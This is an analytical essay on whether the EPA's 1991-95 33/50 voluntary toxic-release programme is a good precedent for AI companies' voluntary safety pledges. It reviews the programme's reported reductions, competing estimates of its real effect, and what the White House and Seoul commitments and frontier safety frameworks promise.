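# The US 33/50 toxic-release programme as a precedent for AI developers' voluntary safety pledges

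## The 33/50 programme and the pledges AI developers have made

From 1991 to 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to voluntarily cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Its national goals were to cut releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, measured from 1988 levels. The reported cuts exceeded both goals. Companies that joined could choose their own targets and faced no penalty for missing them. But the law required every sizeable factory that used the chemicals in quantity to send EPA an annual figure for each chemical, whether or not its owner had pledged anything. The factories produced these figures themselves, usually by estimating, and nobody outside the companies routinely checked them.

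Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made voluntary public commitments to governments on safety, security and transparency. These commitments had no legal force when the companies made them, and there was no equivalent of the compulsory annual form for reporting toxic releases. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did next. 33/50 is an obvious example for anyone who thinks that simply asking companies can work. Whether it is a good example for AI depends on how much of the result came from the asking, and on how much of what outsiders know about the result came from the compulsory forms.

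Those forms feed the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database of what large US facilities release into air, water and land and how they manage the rest of their toxic waste. EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?* traces the TRI to the disaster at Bhopal, India, in December 1984, when methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant and killed thousands of people. A serious release at a similar plant in West Virginia followed in 1985. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the TRI. The law required factories to disclose their releases but did not limit them, in the hope that publicity would achieve some of what regulation would. It also did not require new measurements. Under the relevant provision, the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms*, a factory may use monitoring data it already collects under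 other laws or, failing that, "reasonable estimates".

Publicity about toxic releases was prompting companies to make pledges before 33/50 existed. The economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason, who studied the programme while it was running, described examples in the magazine *Resources* in May 1994. When the first TRI figures came out, Monsanto discovered that it was one of the country's largest polluters. It was violating no environmental standard, but its chief executive promised to cut its toxic air releases by 90% by the end of 1992. Citizen groups then paid for a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that named the ten biggest corporate polluters of land, of water and of air. Companies that featured prominently in it went straight to EPA with pledges. Mandatory disclosure had therefore given large companies a reason to make pledges by the time EPA designed a voluntary programme.

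### How 33/50 worked

EPA chose its 17 chemicals from the 320 or so then on the TRI list. They included solvents such as toluene and xylenes, metals such as lead and mercury, cyanide compounds, and benzene. All posed health or environmental concerns, industry used them in large volumes, and EPA thought companies could reduce them by changing their processes instead of treating the waste afterwards. The programme counted "releases and transfers", meaning the pounds a facility released on site plus the pounds it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. Waste sent off site to be recycled or burned as fuel did not count. On this measure the 1988 total was about 1.5 billion pounds, so the 50% goal meant cutting roughly 750 million.

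Companies first heard of the programme in February 1991, when EPA wrote to the chief executives of parent companies rather than plant managers. It began with the 600 or so companies that had the largest totals. To join, a company sent back a short letter with a company-wide goal for 1995. In July, EPA (1991) announced that 236 companies had made clear commitments, and it published their names. William Reilly, then head of the agency, called the programme "a promising experiment to see if voluntary goals can work" alongside ordinary regulation.

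The 33/50 programme let companies set their own terms. In a question-and-answer sheet attached to its *33/50 Program Progress Update* (1995), EPA told companies that they could set a goal at any level. They could apply it to only some of their facilities or some of the 17 chemicals, measure it from a year other than 1988, and revise it if, say, production rose unexpectedly. The pledged cuts on EPA's list of members range from under 15% to 100%. Some companies tied their goals to output, so a growing business could meet its goal while its releases rose, and some offered general support without a numerical goal.

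EPA's *33/50 Program The Final Record* (1999) puts the pledges that EPA could add up at 370 million pounds, about half of the reduction the 1995 goal required. But the goal applied to the national total, which included releases from companies that had never answered EPA's letter. Any cuts those companies made for their own reasons also counted towards the goal.

Companies that joined 33/50 received mostly public recognition. EPA sent every member a Certificate of Appreciation on enrolment and named members in its progress reports and press releases. In 1994 more than 300 companies received another certificate for eliminating their releases and transfers of the target chemicals or cutting them by more than a million pounds. EPA also ran workshops on pollution prevention. It said it would not be more lenient with members when enforcing other laws, and the limited evidence that Arora and Cason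 found is consistent with this. Of the 23 companies fined in 1993 under the main US law on toxic substances, eight were 33/50 members, and those eight received the highest fines.

The pledges were unenforceable, and EPA did not penalise companies that stayed out, dropped out or fell short. EPA said it would not judge any single company's goal or performance, since it measured progress only in aggregate. The key to its list of companies did include codes for "declined" and "withdrawn". EPA also printed each member's reported releases for 1988 and 1992 beside its pledge, so a journalist or a neighbour could judge the company's progress. The list did not show whether the reported figures were right. In March 1995 EPA was still considering whether it might have to verify reductions before giving companies further recognition for them.

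Most companies ignored the invitation or never got one. Of the 10,167 companies EPA counted with facilities that had reported the target chemicals, 1,294 (13%) joined, but they accounted for over 60% of 1988 releases and transfers. Among the largest emitters, which EPA had pursued hardest, 64% signed up, compared with fewer than 14% of the smaller companies. This pattern helped the programme's reach, but it also means that members and non-members were different sorts of company from the start, which complicates any comparison between them.

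### What AI developers have promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first AI pledges at the White House in July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

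All of them accepted the same eight commitments, which the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) sets out in full:

- "red-teaming" of models, meaning deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, by outside experts as well as staff;
- sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft and leaks;
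- rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws;
- helping users to recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
- publishing reports on what each major new model can do, where it fails and how people should and should not use it;
- research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- building AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

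A typical 33/50 pledge was a number, whereas the AI companies' commitments mostly say that they will "invest in", "work toward" or "prioritize" something. It is hard to say when a company has invested enough in cybersecurity to have kept its word, and Wang and colleagues had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company. The scope also differed between signatories. In the July text, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any yet released. In September the White House changed this, for the new signatories, to models more powerful than the company's own best.

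The next round of pledges was more international. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the 16 had already signed at the White House. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, and xAI from the United States. Four more companies had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its list.

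The Seoul text restates the eight White House promises as current best practice and adds a commitment closer to a target. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, to assess whether its models had crossed them, and to explain what it would do if they had. If no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. As with 33/50, each company would choose its own level. The signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about all this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

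The Seoul signatories were to publish their thresholds and procedures, in documents known as frontier safety frameworks, before the next summit, in France. A few companies had begun earlier. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had proposed the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of the other eight signatories had published nothing similar, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, while IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind.

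Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, for example, required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine of the twelve frameworks included some kind of capability threshold, and eight included conditions under which the company would halt development. All twelve allowed for later revision, so these developers, like 33/50 members, can change their own goals.

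The White House signatories said that they intended their commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". President Biden's executive order on AI, issued later in 2023, was later rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that this left the companies' promises in place. The commitments still stand on their own terms, although the clause does not specify whose regulations would count, and a company might argue that newer European or Californian rules have superseded parts of the commitments. The Seoul commitments have no expiry date and remain voluntary.

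The frameworks now have some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Publishing a framework and following it are therefore no longer voluntary for companies the law covers. In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but it supports the binding EU AI Act.

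California's approach to AI developers is close to the reverse of the 33/50 arrangement of 1991. Under 33/50, the law fixed what companies had to report but let them set their own goals. California requires a developer to follow its own framework but lets it decide where the thresholds lie. A pound of toluene is the same at every factory, but two developers can mean quite different things by a dangerous capability.

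### Three tests for a claim of progress

EPA announced that releases had fallen by half. This was a headline reduction, meaning a fall in the reported total since the baseline year, whatever caused it. Such a figure shows that voluntary pledges succeeded only if it passes three independent tests: the figure is correct (accuracy), the pledges caused the fall (attribution), and it measures the harm that people care about (relevance).

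Accuracy is in doubt whenever a company estimates its own figures. If a factory switches to a formula that gives a lower estimate of its emissions, its reported releases fall even though it emits as much toluene as before. Such "paper reductions" were a known possibility at the time. EPA's *1994 Toxics Release Inventory Public Data Release* lists changes in estimation techniques among the reasons a reported quantity might fall.

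The choice of baseline shows why progress towards a goal cannot always be attributed to a pledge. EPA measured progress from 1988 because that was the latest year with data when it designed the programme. Cuts that companies made in 1989 and 1990, before any of them had heard of 33/50, therefore counted towards the goal. EPA itself warned against crediting those cuts to the programme, though they may have been real.

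The 33/50 total did not weight chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of toluene counted as much as a pound of mercury. EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025) cautions that a small quantity of one TRI chemical can pose a greater risk than a large quantity of another. Toluene alone made up about a quarter of the 1988 total. A company that used a lot of it could halve its figure by changing solvents, without reducing its mercury. EPA now also calculates a hazard figure by multiplying each chemical's pounds by a toxicity weight.

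The same questions apply when a developer announces that its new model is safely below its threshold for help with biological weapons. The announcement may be wrong because the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. The company might also have run the same tests without any pledge. Wang and colleagues have this possibility in mind when they ask companies to report what they changed after signing. And a model's score on laboratory questions may be a poor guide to what a determined person could do with the model after release.

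## What EPA's totals show once other causes are taken out

EPA's closing account, *The Final Record*, puts releases and transfers (from here on, "releases") of the 17 chemicals at 1,496 million pounds for 1988, 1,265 million for 1990 and 672 million for 1995. That is a fall of 55% in seven years, which exceeded the programme's 50% goal. EPA said that the programme had reached the goal in 1994, a year early. The 1994 total was about 370,000 pounds above half the 1988 figure, but this gap is trivial, since factories can revise old reports at any time and the totals shift slightly from one edition of the data to the next.

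One table in *The Final Record* also appears to misstate the total reduction between 1988 and 1995, giving it as 895.5 million pounds. Subtracting the 1995 total from the 1988 total gives 823.8 million, and so does adding up the table's entries for members and non-members. EPA seems to have subtracted the 1996 total instead. The percentages beside the figure are right, but anyone who quotes the 895.5 million overstates the reduction by about 72 million pounds.

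Of the 779 companies whose pledges EPA could check, 593 met or beat their pledge and 186 fell short. EPA could not calculate a result against the 1988 baseline for the other 515 members. The 593 successful companies had promised to cut their releases by 316 million pounds and cut them by 492 million. But they had already cut 149 million pounds by 1990, before anyone had asked them for a pledge, and that was nearly half of what they went on to promise. A company could therefore keep its pledge even if the pledge had little effect. The 186 companies that missed their pledges had promised cuts of 54 million pounds and made cuts of 14 million. Their reported releases were slightly higher in 1995 than in 1990, so all of their net progress came before the programme.

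### From 55% to 11%

In *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2002), the political scientist Kathryn Harrison subtracted the reductions that the programme probably did not cause from EPA's figures. Her calculation uses only the top three rows of this table. The row for 15 chemicals sums EPA's figures for individual chemicals.

| Releases, in millions of pounds | 1988 | 1990 | 1995 | Fall, 1988–90 | Fall, 1990–95 |
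|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 members | 934.5 | 743.4 | 337.5 | 20.5% | 54.6% |
| Non-members | 561.6 | 521.9 | 334.8 | 7.1% | 35.8% |
| All companies, 17 chemicals | 1,496.1 | 1,265.3 | 672.3 | 15.4% | 46.9% |
| All companies, the 15 chemicals that do not deplete ozone | 1,290.0 | 1,080.0 | 646.6 | 16.3% | 40.1% |
| All companies, other TRI chemicals | 2,524.1 | 2,163.4 | 1,616.8 | 14.3% | 25.3% |

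EPA's totals fell by 823.8 million pounds overall. Of this drop, 230.9 million pounds (28%) came between 1988 and 1990, before the programme began. The remaining 592.9 million pounds equal 47% of the 1990 total.

Non-members made 187.1 million pounds of the remaining cuts. That leaves 405.9 million pounds for the members, or 32% of the 1990 total.

Members would presumably have reduced their releases somewhat without the programme, as non-members did. If members' releases had fallen at the non-members' rate of 35.8%, they would have dropped by 266.5 million pounds. The actual drop was about 139 million pounds larger, a difference equal to 11% of the 1990 total. This figure, from Harrison, is about a sixth of the headline reduction.

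Members cut their releases by 19 percentage points more than non-members did. Janice Mazurek, crediting Harrison, explains in *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* (2002) that this figure overstates the programme's effect because it applies only to members' releases, whereas the national goal covered everyone's. Members accounted for 59% of releases in 1990, so their extra reduction amounts to about 11 percentage points of the national total (59% of 19).

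GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did a similar subtraction for 1988 to 1992 in *Toxic Substances* (1994). It found that about 40% of the reported reduction came before the programme began and that non-members made about 26% of the reduction. Without the non-members' cuts, the country would have missed the interim goal. It would also have missed the final goal of 748 million pounds, because members cut only 597 million between 1988 and 1995.

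All of this depends on the choice of baseline year. Mazurek shows that the reduction achieved by 1994 drops from 51% to 28% if one counts from 1991 instead of 1988. Counting from 1991 is probably too harsh, since companies that got EPA's letter early that year had months in which to act on it. But 1990 may be too kind. Releases fell by 249 million pounds between 1990 and 1991, more than in any other year, and a factory with a large cut to report for 1991 may well have ordered the equipment before the letter arrived. Mazurek cites a study by INFORM, an environmental research group, which found that 31% of members had begun work on reductions before 1991. (Canada's ARET scheme later made the problem worse by letting each facility pick its own base year.)

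The 1990 totals also include a spike in Utah, where factories reported 10 million pounds of the 17 chemicals for 1989, 38 million for 1990 and 8 million for 1991. Members reported nearly all of Utah's 1990 amount. *The Final Record* does not explain the spike, which inflates the members' starting point and therefore their apparent progress. Leaving Utah out reduces the excess from 139 million pounds to 118 million.

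### Whether 11% is really a maximum

Harrison concludes that the programme cut releases by "less than 11 percent". Her reason is self-selection. Companies that were already planning large cuts because of bad publicity, new regulations or a chance to save money had the most to gain from signing up and taking the credit. The programme would then not have caused their extra cuts.

EPA's figures for the years before the programme support her. Between 1988 and 1990, the companies that later joined cut their releases by 20.5%, compared with 7.1% for those that stayed out. Members' compound annual rate of reduction rose from 10.8% before the programme to 14.6% during it, while non-members' rose from 3.6% to 8.5%. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank slightly, from 7.2 percentage points to 6.1, whereas it should have grown if joining had made companies cut faster.

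On this test, the members' extra progress is entirely a continuation of their earlier trend. The test is crude because it infers that trend from only two years. Companies also tend to make their cheapest cuts first, so members might have slowed down without the programme, in which case it helped them keep up their pace.

However, the programme may also have influenced non-members. EPA had written to most of them, and those it wrote to accounted for roughly five-sixths of all non-members' 1988 releases. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020) point out in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects* that a voluntary programme can spread information about ways of cutting pollution to companies outside it, and that standard evaluation methods give the wrong answer when this happens. If non-members cut their releases partly because of 33/50, subtracting their rate removes part of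 the programme's effect, and 11% is no longer a maximum. According to Mazurek, EPA concluded that the programme had influenced non-members.

Harrison accepts that some non-members may have read the programme as a hint that regulation was coming, but she would look for other explanations first because companies were already making deep cuts before it began. That reason is less convincing for non-members, because the deep early cuts came mostly from future members. Non-members' cuts did speed up after 1990, and that still needs an explanation.

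However, the timing doesn't fit the spread of know-how very well. EPA data quoted by GAO show that non-members' releases fell by about 22% over 1991 and 1992. In 1993 they fell by only 0.6%, while members' releases fell by 20%, according to EPA's 1995 progress update. New techniques would probably spread gradually. A sharp fall that then nearly stops looks more like a reaction to an event, which could have been EPA's letters but could as easily have been a change in the law or the economy.

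The figures for 1993 are the best single-year evidence that membership mattered. By 1996, the first year after the programme, the difference had disappeared, with non-members cutting by 11.0% and members by 10.4%. This could mean that members made less effort once the programme ended, or had run out of easy cuts.

Harrison is probably right that the effect was below 11%, since self-selection is visible in the figures, while the programme's influence on non-members is so far only a possibility. But this is a judgement about which bias is larger and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

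### The ozone treaty and the Clean Air Act

Two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane (TCA), damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty amended in 1990 and 1992, called for an end to their production. The United States banned production of both by 1 January 1996. Reported releases of the two chemicals fell from 185 million pounds in 1990 to 26 million in 1995, and nearly all of this was TCA. Factories filed 4,219 forms on TCA for 1990 and 795 for 1995.

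That drop accounts for 27% of the total reduction between 1990 and 1995, and it would have happened even if EPA had never invited companies to join the programme. A company that already had to stop using TCA could join 33/50, pledge to stop using it, and receive a certificate.

EPA acknowledges the overlap but replies that releases of the other 15 chemicals also fell by 50% between 1988 and 1995. This is correct (49.9% before rounding), and it rules out the ozone treaty as the sole cause. But EPA again counts from 1988. About a third of the 15 chemicals' fall had happened by 1990, and the reduction measured from 1990 is 40%.

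The production ban affected members and non-members alike, so subtracting the non-members' rate already removes much of the ban's effect from Harrison's estimate. Taking off another 27% would therefore be a mistake. How much the subtraction removes depends on which companies had been using TCA, and *The Final Record* gives releases by chemical and by membership only separately.

The overlap with air pollution law is harder to measure and may be larger. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required EPA to regulate smog-forming and hazardous air pollutants, and Harrison notes that these rules could be expected to cover all 17 chemicals. According to GAO, EPA deliberately chose chemicals that the amendments were about to regulate, so that members could also benefit from another part of the law. Companies that made significant cuts before EPA proposed a standard would get extra time to comply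 with it. The extension was six years, according to a companion GAO report, *Status of EPA's Efforts to Reduce Toxic Releases*. Companies therefore had a legal incentive to make early cuts in the programme's chemicals while it was running.

The treaty and the Clean Air Act amendments clearly drove some of the reductions, according to a Resources article by the editors of *Reality Check*, a book of case studies on voluntary environmental programmes. An example that Harrison gives from Canada suggests that regulation can account for most of a reduction. Among facilities that reported to Canada's compulsory inventory of toxic releases every year from 1993 to 1998, on-site releases fell by 37%. Harrison and a colleague then excluded the pulp and paper industry, which faced new national regulations, and a Quebec plant that had changed its process after enforcement action. Releases from the remaining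 facilities had risen by 7%.

### Comparison with other chemicals

EPA's comparison of the 17 chemicals with the rest of the TRI list is a better argument for the programme than its before-and-after totals. From 1988 to 1990, releases of the two groups fell at about the same rate, by 15% for the 17 chemicals and 14% for the others. From 1990 to 1995, releases of the 17 chemicals fell much more, by 47% compared with 25% for the others.

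This comparison avoids two of the problems with comparing members and non-members. The two groups of chemicals had similar trends before the programme, and any cuts that non-members made because of 33/50 are counted as part of its effect. If the 17 chemicals had fallen only as fast as the others, releases in 1995 would have been 273 million pounds higher. Without the two ozone-depleting chemicals, the difference is 161 million pounds, which is not far from the 139 million that Harrison found using a different comparison.

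The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck. EPA had picked chemicals that were due for regulation, so their releases would be expected to fall faster than average even without the programme. In 1996, after the programme had ended, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by another 11% while releases of the others barely changed. EPA lists this among the programme's achievements, and some members had set goals for later years. But the same pattern would appear if regulation had been reducing these releases all along.

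The result also depends on which other chemicals are included. In its 1995 update, EPA compared the 17 with a group that had releases of 5,000 million pounds in 1988, and that group's releases had fallen by 24% before the programme began. The group in *The Final Record*, which leaves out ammonia, hydrochloric acid and sulphuric acid among others, is about half that size, and its releases had fallen by 14%. The 1995 list makes the programme look better, because releases of the 17 fell more slowly than those of the others before the programme and faster once it began. But in 1993 releases of the others on that list again fell faster, by 13% compared with 11% for the 17. EPA attributed this partly to a large drop in the injection of waste into underground wells, a method that factories seldom used for the 17 chemicals. A change in how a few industries dispose of a few bulky wastes can apparently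 determine which group's releases fall faster.

### What the totals leave out

A factory's total could fall because it cleaned up its process or simply because it made less, and the total alone doesn't show which. According to GAO, when EPA asked more than 1,200 facilities why their reported waste had changed between 1989 and 1990, nearly 70% attributed at least part of the change to production levels. A factory that closed would also have counted towards the national goal.

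A company could also switch to a different chemical. The National Academies' *Promoting Industry-Initiated Environmental Programs* points out that the programme would have credited such a company with reducing the original chemical. If the substitute was not on the TRI list, it would not have shown up in the data, even if it was just as toxic.

EPA had hoped that companies would stop creating toxic waste, but the programme did little to achieve this. From 1991 factories also had to report the total amount of each chemical in their waste, including whatever they recycled, burned for energy or treated. For the 17 chemicals, this total fell by only 2% between 1991 and 1995, from 5,601 million pounds to 5,500 million. Over the same period the amount that factories treated rose by 257 million pounds. EPA concluded that they had reduced releases largely by treating more waste, which is better than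 releasing it but is not what EPA meant by preventing pollution.

Solvents and other organic chemicals made up most of the total, and their releases fell quickly. But releases of the five metals and cyanide fell by only 26% between 1988 and 1995, about half the national goal, and then rose in 1996.

Even perfect data on all of this would not show what the same companies would have done without 33/50. Harrison suggests that governments could find this out for new voluntary programmes by first running small trials that exclude a randomly chosen group of companies. EPA instead eventually invited more than 7,500 companies to join 33/50, so researchers had to work out afterwards how those that joined differed from those that didn't.

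## Companies that joined compared with companies that did not

Economists have compared members with non-members since the late 1990s, but they still disagree about whether joining 33/50 reduced a company's releases. Some estimate that it cut them by nearly half, while others find no effect distinguishable from chance. Two economists named Khanna are prominent in the debate. Madhu Khanna's papers find an effect, whereas Neha Khanna's earlier ones found none.

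### How the studies deal with self-selection

Members were very different from non-members. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied 325 manufacturers, about half of them members. Members averaged about 34,000 employees, compared with about 5,000 for non-members. Members' releases, weighted by toxicity, were nearly eight times as large, and inspectors had visited their plants five times as often in the two years before the programme.

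Researchers can allow for company size and inspections because they have data on both. Self-selection is harder to allow for because it depends on things they can't observe, such as a company's plans before it joined. Most of the studies combine several methods to address it.

One way to account for companies choosing whether to join is to model that choice. The researcher estimates how likely each company was to join, given its size, industry and record, and compares the estimate with what the company did. A company that joined although it seemed unlikely to probably had a reason that the data don't show. The researcher uses these differences to calculate a correction term, which is included when estimating the effect of joining on releases. The correction relies on assumptions about how the hidden reasons are distributed, and nobody can check those assumptions directly.

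Another way is to find an "instrumental variable", meaning something that made companies likelier to join but could not have affected their releases in any other way. A lottery for invitations would have been ideal, but EPA didn't hold one, so several studies use its first mailing, to about 600 companies. Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death*, defend this choice by saying that EPA picked those companies from *Fortune* magazine's rankings and not for their emissions. However, McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, say that EPA did pick companies by their emissions, which agrees with EPA's own account. That matters because large emitters were already under pressure from newspapers and regulators, so they might have cut their releases faster even if EPA had never written to them. The 2017 study controls for the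 parent company's releases in 1990 to try to allow for this.

Panel methods follow the same plants from year to year and test whether a plant's releases fell faster after it joined than other plants' releases did over the same years. This removes the effect of anything permanent about the plant, such as its location. But the comparison works only if members' and non-members' releases would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and the evidence on that is mixed. In EPA's national totals, future members were cutting releases much faster than other companies before 1991. But among the manufacturers that Innes and Sam studied, members cut their releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, while non-members cut theirs by 35.5%. Among the plants that Hoang and colleagues studied, the two groups' releases followed roughly the same trend.

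### Studies that found an effect

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in releases in the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993. Innes and Sam put the estimated fall at under 19%. Khanna and Damon also found that joining lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. The lower current return suggests that members were spending real money.

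Releases were falling almost everywhere in the early 1990s, which weakens this result. An estimate of the programme's effect may include this general decline unless it accounts for changes that affected all companies in a given year. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears after accounting for these changes.

Innes and Sam did allow for it and still found a large effect. Their main analysis covers 319 manufacturers that EPA had invited in 1991, with data from 1989 to 1995. They estimate that joining cut members' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level. Between 70% and 85% of the effect came in 1992, which they treat as the programme's first year because companies joined late in 1991. This timing is odd because the gap between members and non-members in EPA's totals was clearest in 1993, when Innes and Sam find almost no further effect.

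The 45% figure is probably too high. Innes and Sam measured changes in toxicity-weighted pounds instead of percentages, and members released far more to begin with. If every company, member or not, had cut its releases by 40%, the average member's releases would have fallen by about 0.36 million weighted pounds and the average non-member's by about 0.05 million. Their estimate could count much of that gap as an effect of joining, even if joining had made no difference. They control for numbers of employees and plants, which may help, but probably not enough. The gap in their data is much smaller in percentage terms. Between 1991 and 1995, the average member's releases fell by 50% and the average non-member's by 34%.

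EPA's totals also make the 45% estimate hard to believe. Members' releases fell by 55% between 1990 and 1995. If joining accounted for 45 points of that, everything else, including the ozone treaty and the Clean Air Act, accounted for only about 10. Yet non-members cut their releases by 36% without joining. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because EPA did not weight its totals by toxicity, but the discrepancy is large.

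Later studies looked at individual plants. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program on toxic releases*, found that members cut their releases significantly faster than non-members. The effect was weaker when they measured participation by company instead of by plant. Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, quote Bi and Khanna's coefficients as between −0.188 and −0.237. If these are in logarithms, as Zhang and Khanna's own are, joining lowered releases by about 17% to 21%. Members' total releases in 1995 were 29% lower than if they had fallen at the non-members' rate since 1990, so on these estimates joining explains a good part of that gap, but not all of it.

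Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020) allowed for the programme's influence on non-members and found a larger effect than earlier studies had. In their model, a plant outside the programme could learn from a sister plant that had joined, or from members elsewhere in its industry. Zhang and Khanna reused their data and method, and estimated that joining lowers a plant's releases by about 11% in a version without such spillovers and by about 29% in a similar version with them.

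The model also implies a large effect on non-members. About 5% of the plants in the data had joined by the end of 1991. In an industry with that share of members, non-members' releases in 1992 would have been about 19% lower than without the programme. This would help explain why non-members' releases fell so quickly in 1991 and 1992. But plants may have been more likely to join in industries that expected new regulation, which would have given non-members there their own reason to cut releases. The model allows for a steady trend in each industry, but not for a sudden change in one.

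### Studies that found none

Vidovic and Khanna report in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011) that a 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran found no effect of joining on plants' releases. Without data on which plants took part, Gamper-Rabindran assumed that every plant of a member company did.

Vidovic and Khanna used better data to ask a narrower question, which was whether plants that made their own commitments to EPA cut releases more than other plants owned by member companies. EPA recognised companies, not plants, and a company received its certificate even if only one of its plants took part, so a plant had little extra to gain from making its own commitment. The study compared 126 plants that had made commitments with 1,908 that had not, across 197 member companies. Between 1991 and 1995, releases fell by 46% at the plants with commitments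 and by 43% at the others. After adjusting for other differences, Vidovic and Khanna found that the commitments had no significant effect.

Their result is weak evidence on whether 33/50 worked as a whole, because all 2,034 plants belonged to companies that had joined. Vidovic and Khanna point out that a company that had pledged a cut without naming any plants still had to make the cut somewhere. If the programme had led such companies to reduce releases equally at all their plants, this comparison would show no effect.

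The estimates are also very imprecise. One estimate in Vidovic and Khanna's supplementary *Sensitivity Analysis* (2011) is that a plant's commitment lowers its releases by 10%, but the margin of error runs from a 63% reduction to more than a doubling. Bi and Khanna's estimate is well within that range. The supplement also uses toxicity weights and a much wider sample that includes plants of non-member companies, and again finds no significant effect, with wide margins of error. These results fail to detect an effect, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the effect was zero.

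### Why the answers differ

| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect of joining |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Companies in the chemical industry, 1991–93 | Releases lower by under 19% |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2007 | Companies | None once general yearly changes are removed |
| Innes and Sam | 319 manufacturers, 1989–95 | Releases lower by over 45% of their 1990 level |
| Gamper-Rabindran | Plants, counting all plants of a member as members | None |
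| Bi and Khanna | Plants, whether or not the parent company joined | Releases lower by roughly 17% to 21% |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2011 | Committed and uncommitted plants of the same 197 members | None detected, with wide margins |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8,670 plants, allowing for spillovers | Larger than in earlier studies |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define membership. If a company promised cuts at two of its ten plants, counting all ten dilutes the effect. This may be why Gamper-Rabindran found no effect and why Bi and Khanna's effect shrank when they measured membership by company. But a company would naturally volunteer the plants where it already expected to make cuts, so the larger plant-level effect could partly reflect that selection.

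The choice of comparison group matters just as much. In Vidovic and Khanna's sample of publicly traded companies, the 197 members cut their releases by 42.4% between 1991 and 1995, while the 171 non-members cut theirs by 43.6%. Across all the companies in EPA's data, members cut by 41.8% and non-members by 30.4%. So the gap between members and non-members disappears among large listed companies, even without statistical correction. One reading is that large companies were cutting anyway, and that the national gap mostly reflects the many small private companies outside the programme.

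Studies also cover different years and chemicals. If the effect came mainly in 1992, a study that ends in 1993 will describe it differently from one that averages over the whole programme. Innes and Sam's list of chemicals includes the two ozone-depleting ones, which they put at under 15% of 1988 releases. If members had relied on these two more than non-members had, a study that includes them will attribute some of the treaty's effect to joining.

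Comparisons that ignore spillovers to non-members also share a weakness with Harrison's subtraction: they may understate what the programme achieved.

### Large polluters and small ones

Zhang and Khanna suggest that the average effect combines opposite effects among large and small polluters. In their account, large polluters that joined cut their releases because people were watching them, while small ones could benefit from a member's reputation without doing much to earn it.

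Their model treats a company's level of emissions, *e*, as a balance between two costs. Cutting emissions is expensive, and so is emitting, because regulators and the public make trouble for polluters. Let *F*(*e*) be the cost of holding emissions down to *e*, and *C*(*e*) the trouble a company faced before the programme. Joining brings some relief, *A*(*e*), because it makes a good impression and regulators turn their attention elsewhere. It also brings extra scrutiny, *G*(*e*), since a company that has made a public promise can be accused of "greenwashing" if it pollutes heavily, and a fixed cost *k*. A company that stays out faces additional pressure, *N*(*e*). In this condensed notation, the total costs are:

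- for a company that joins, *F*(*e*) + *C*(*e*) − *A*(*e*) + *G*(*e*) + *k*;
- for a company that stays out, *F*(*e*) + *C*(*e*) + *N*(*e*).

In each case the company chooses the *e* that minimises its total cost, and it joins if that cost is lower as a member. It will emit less as a member if one more pound of emissions costs it more inside the programme than outside, which happens when *G*′(*e*) > *A*′(*e*) + *N*′(*e*). The prime (′) denotes the cost or relief from one more pound.

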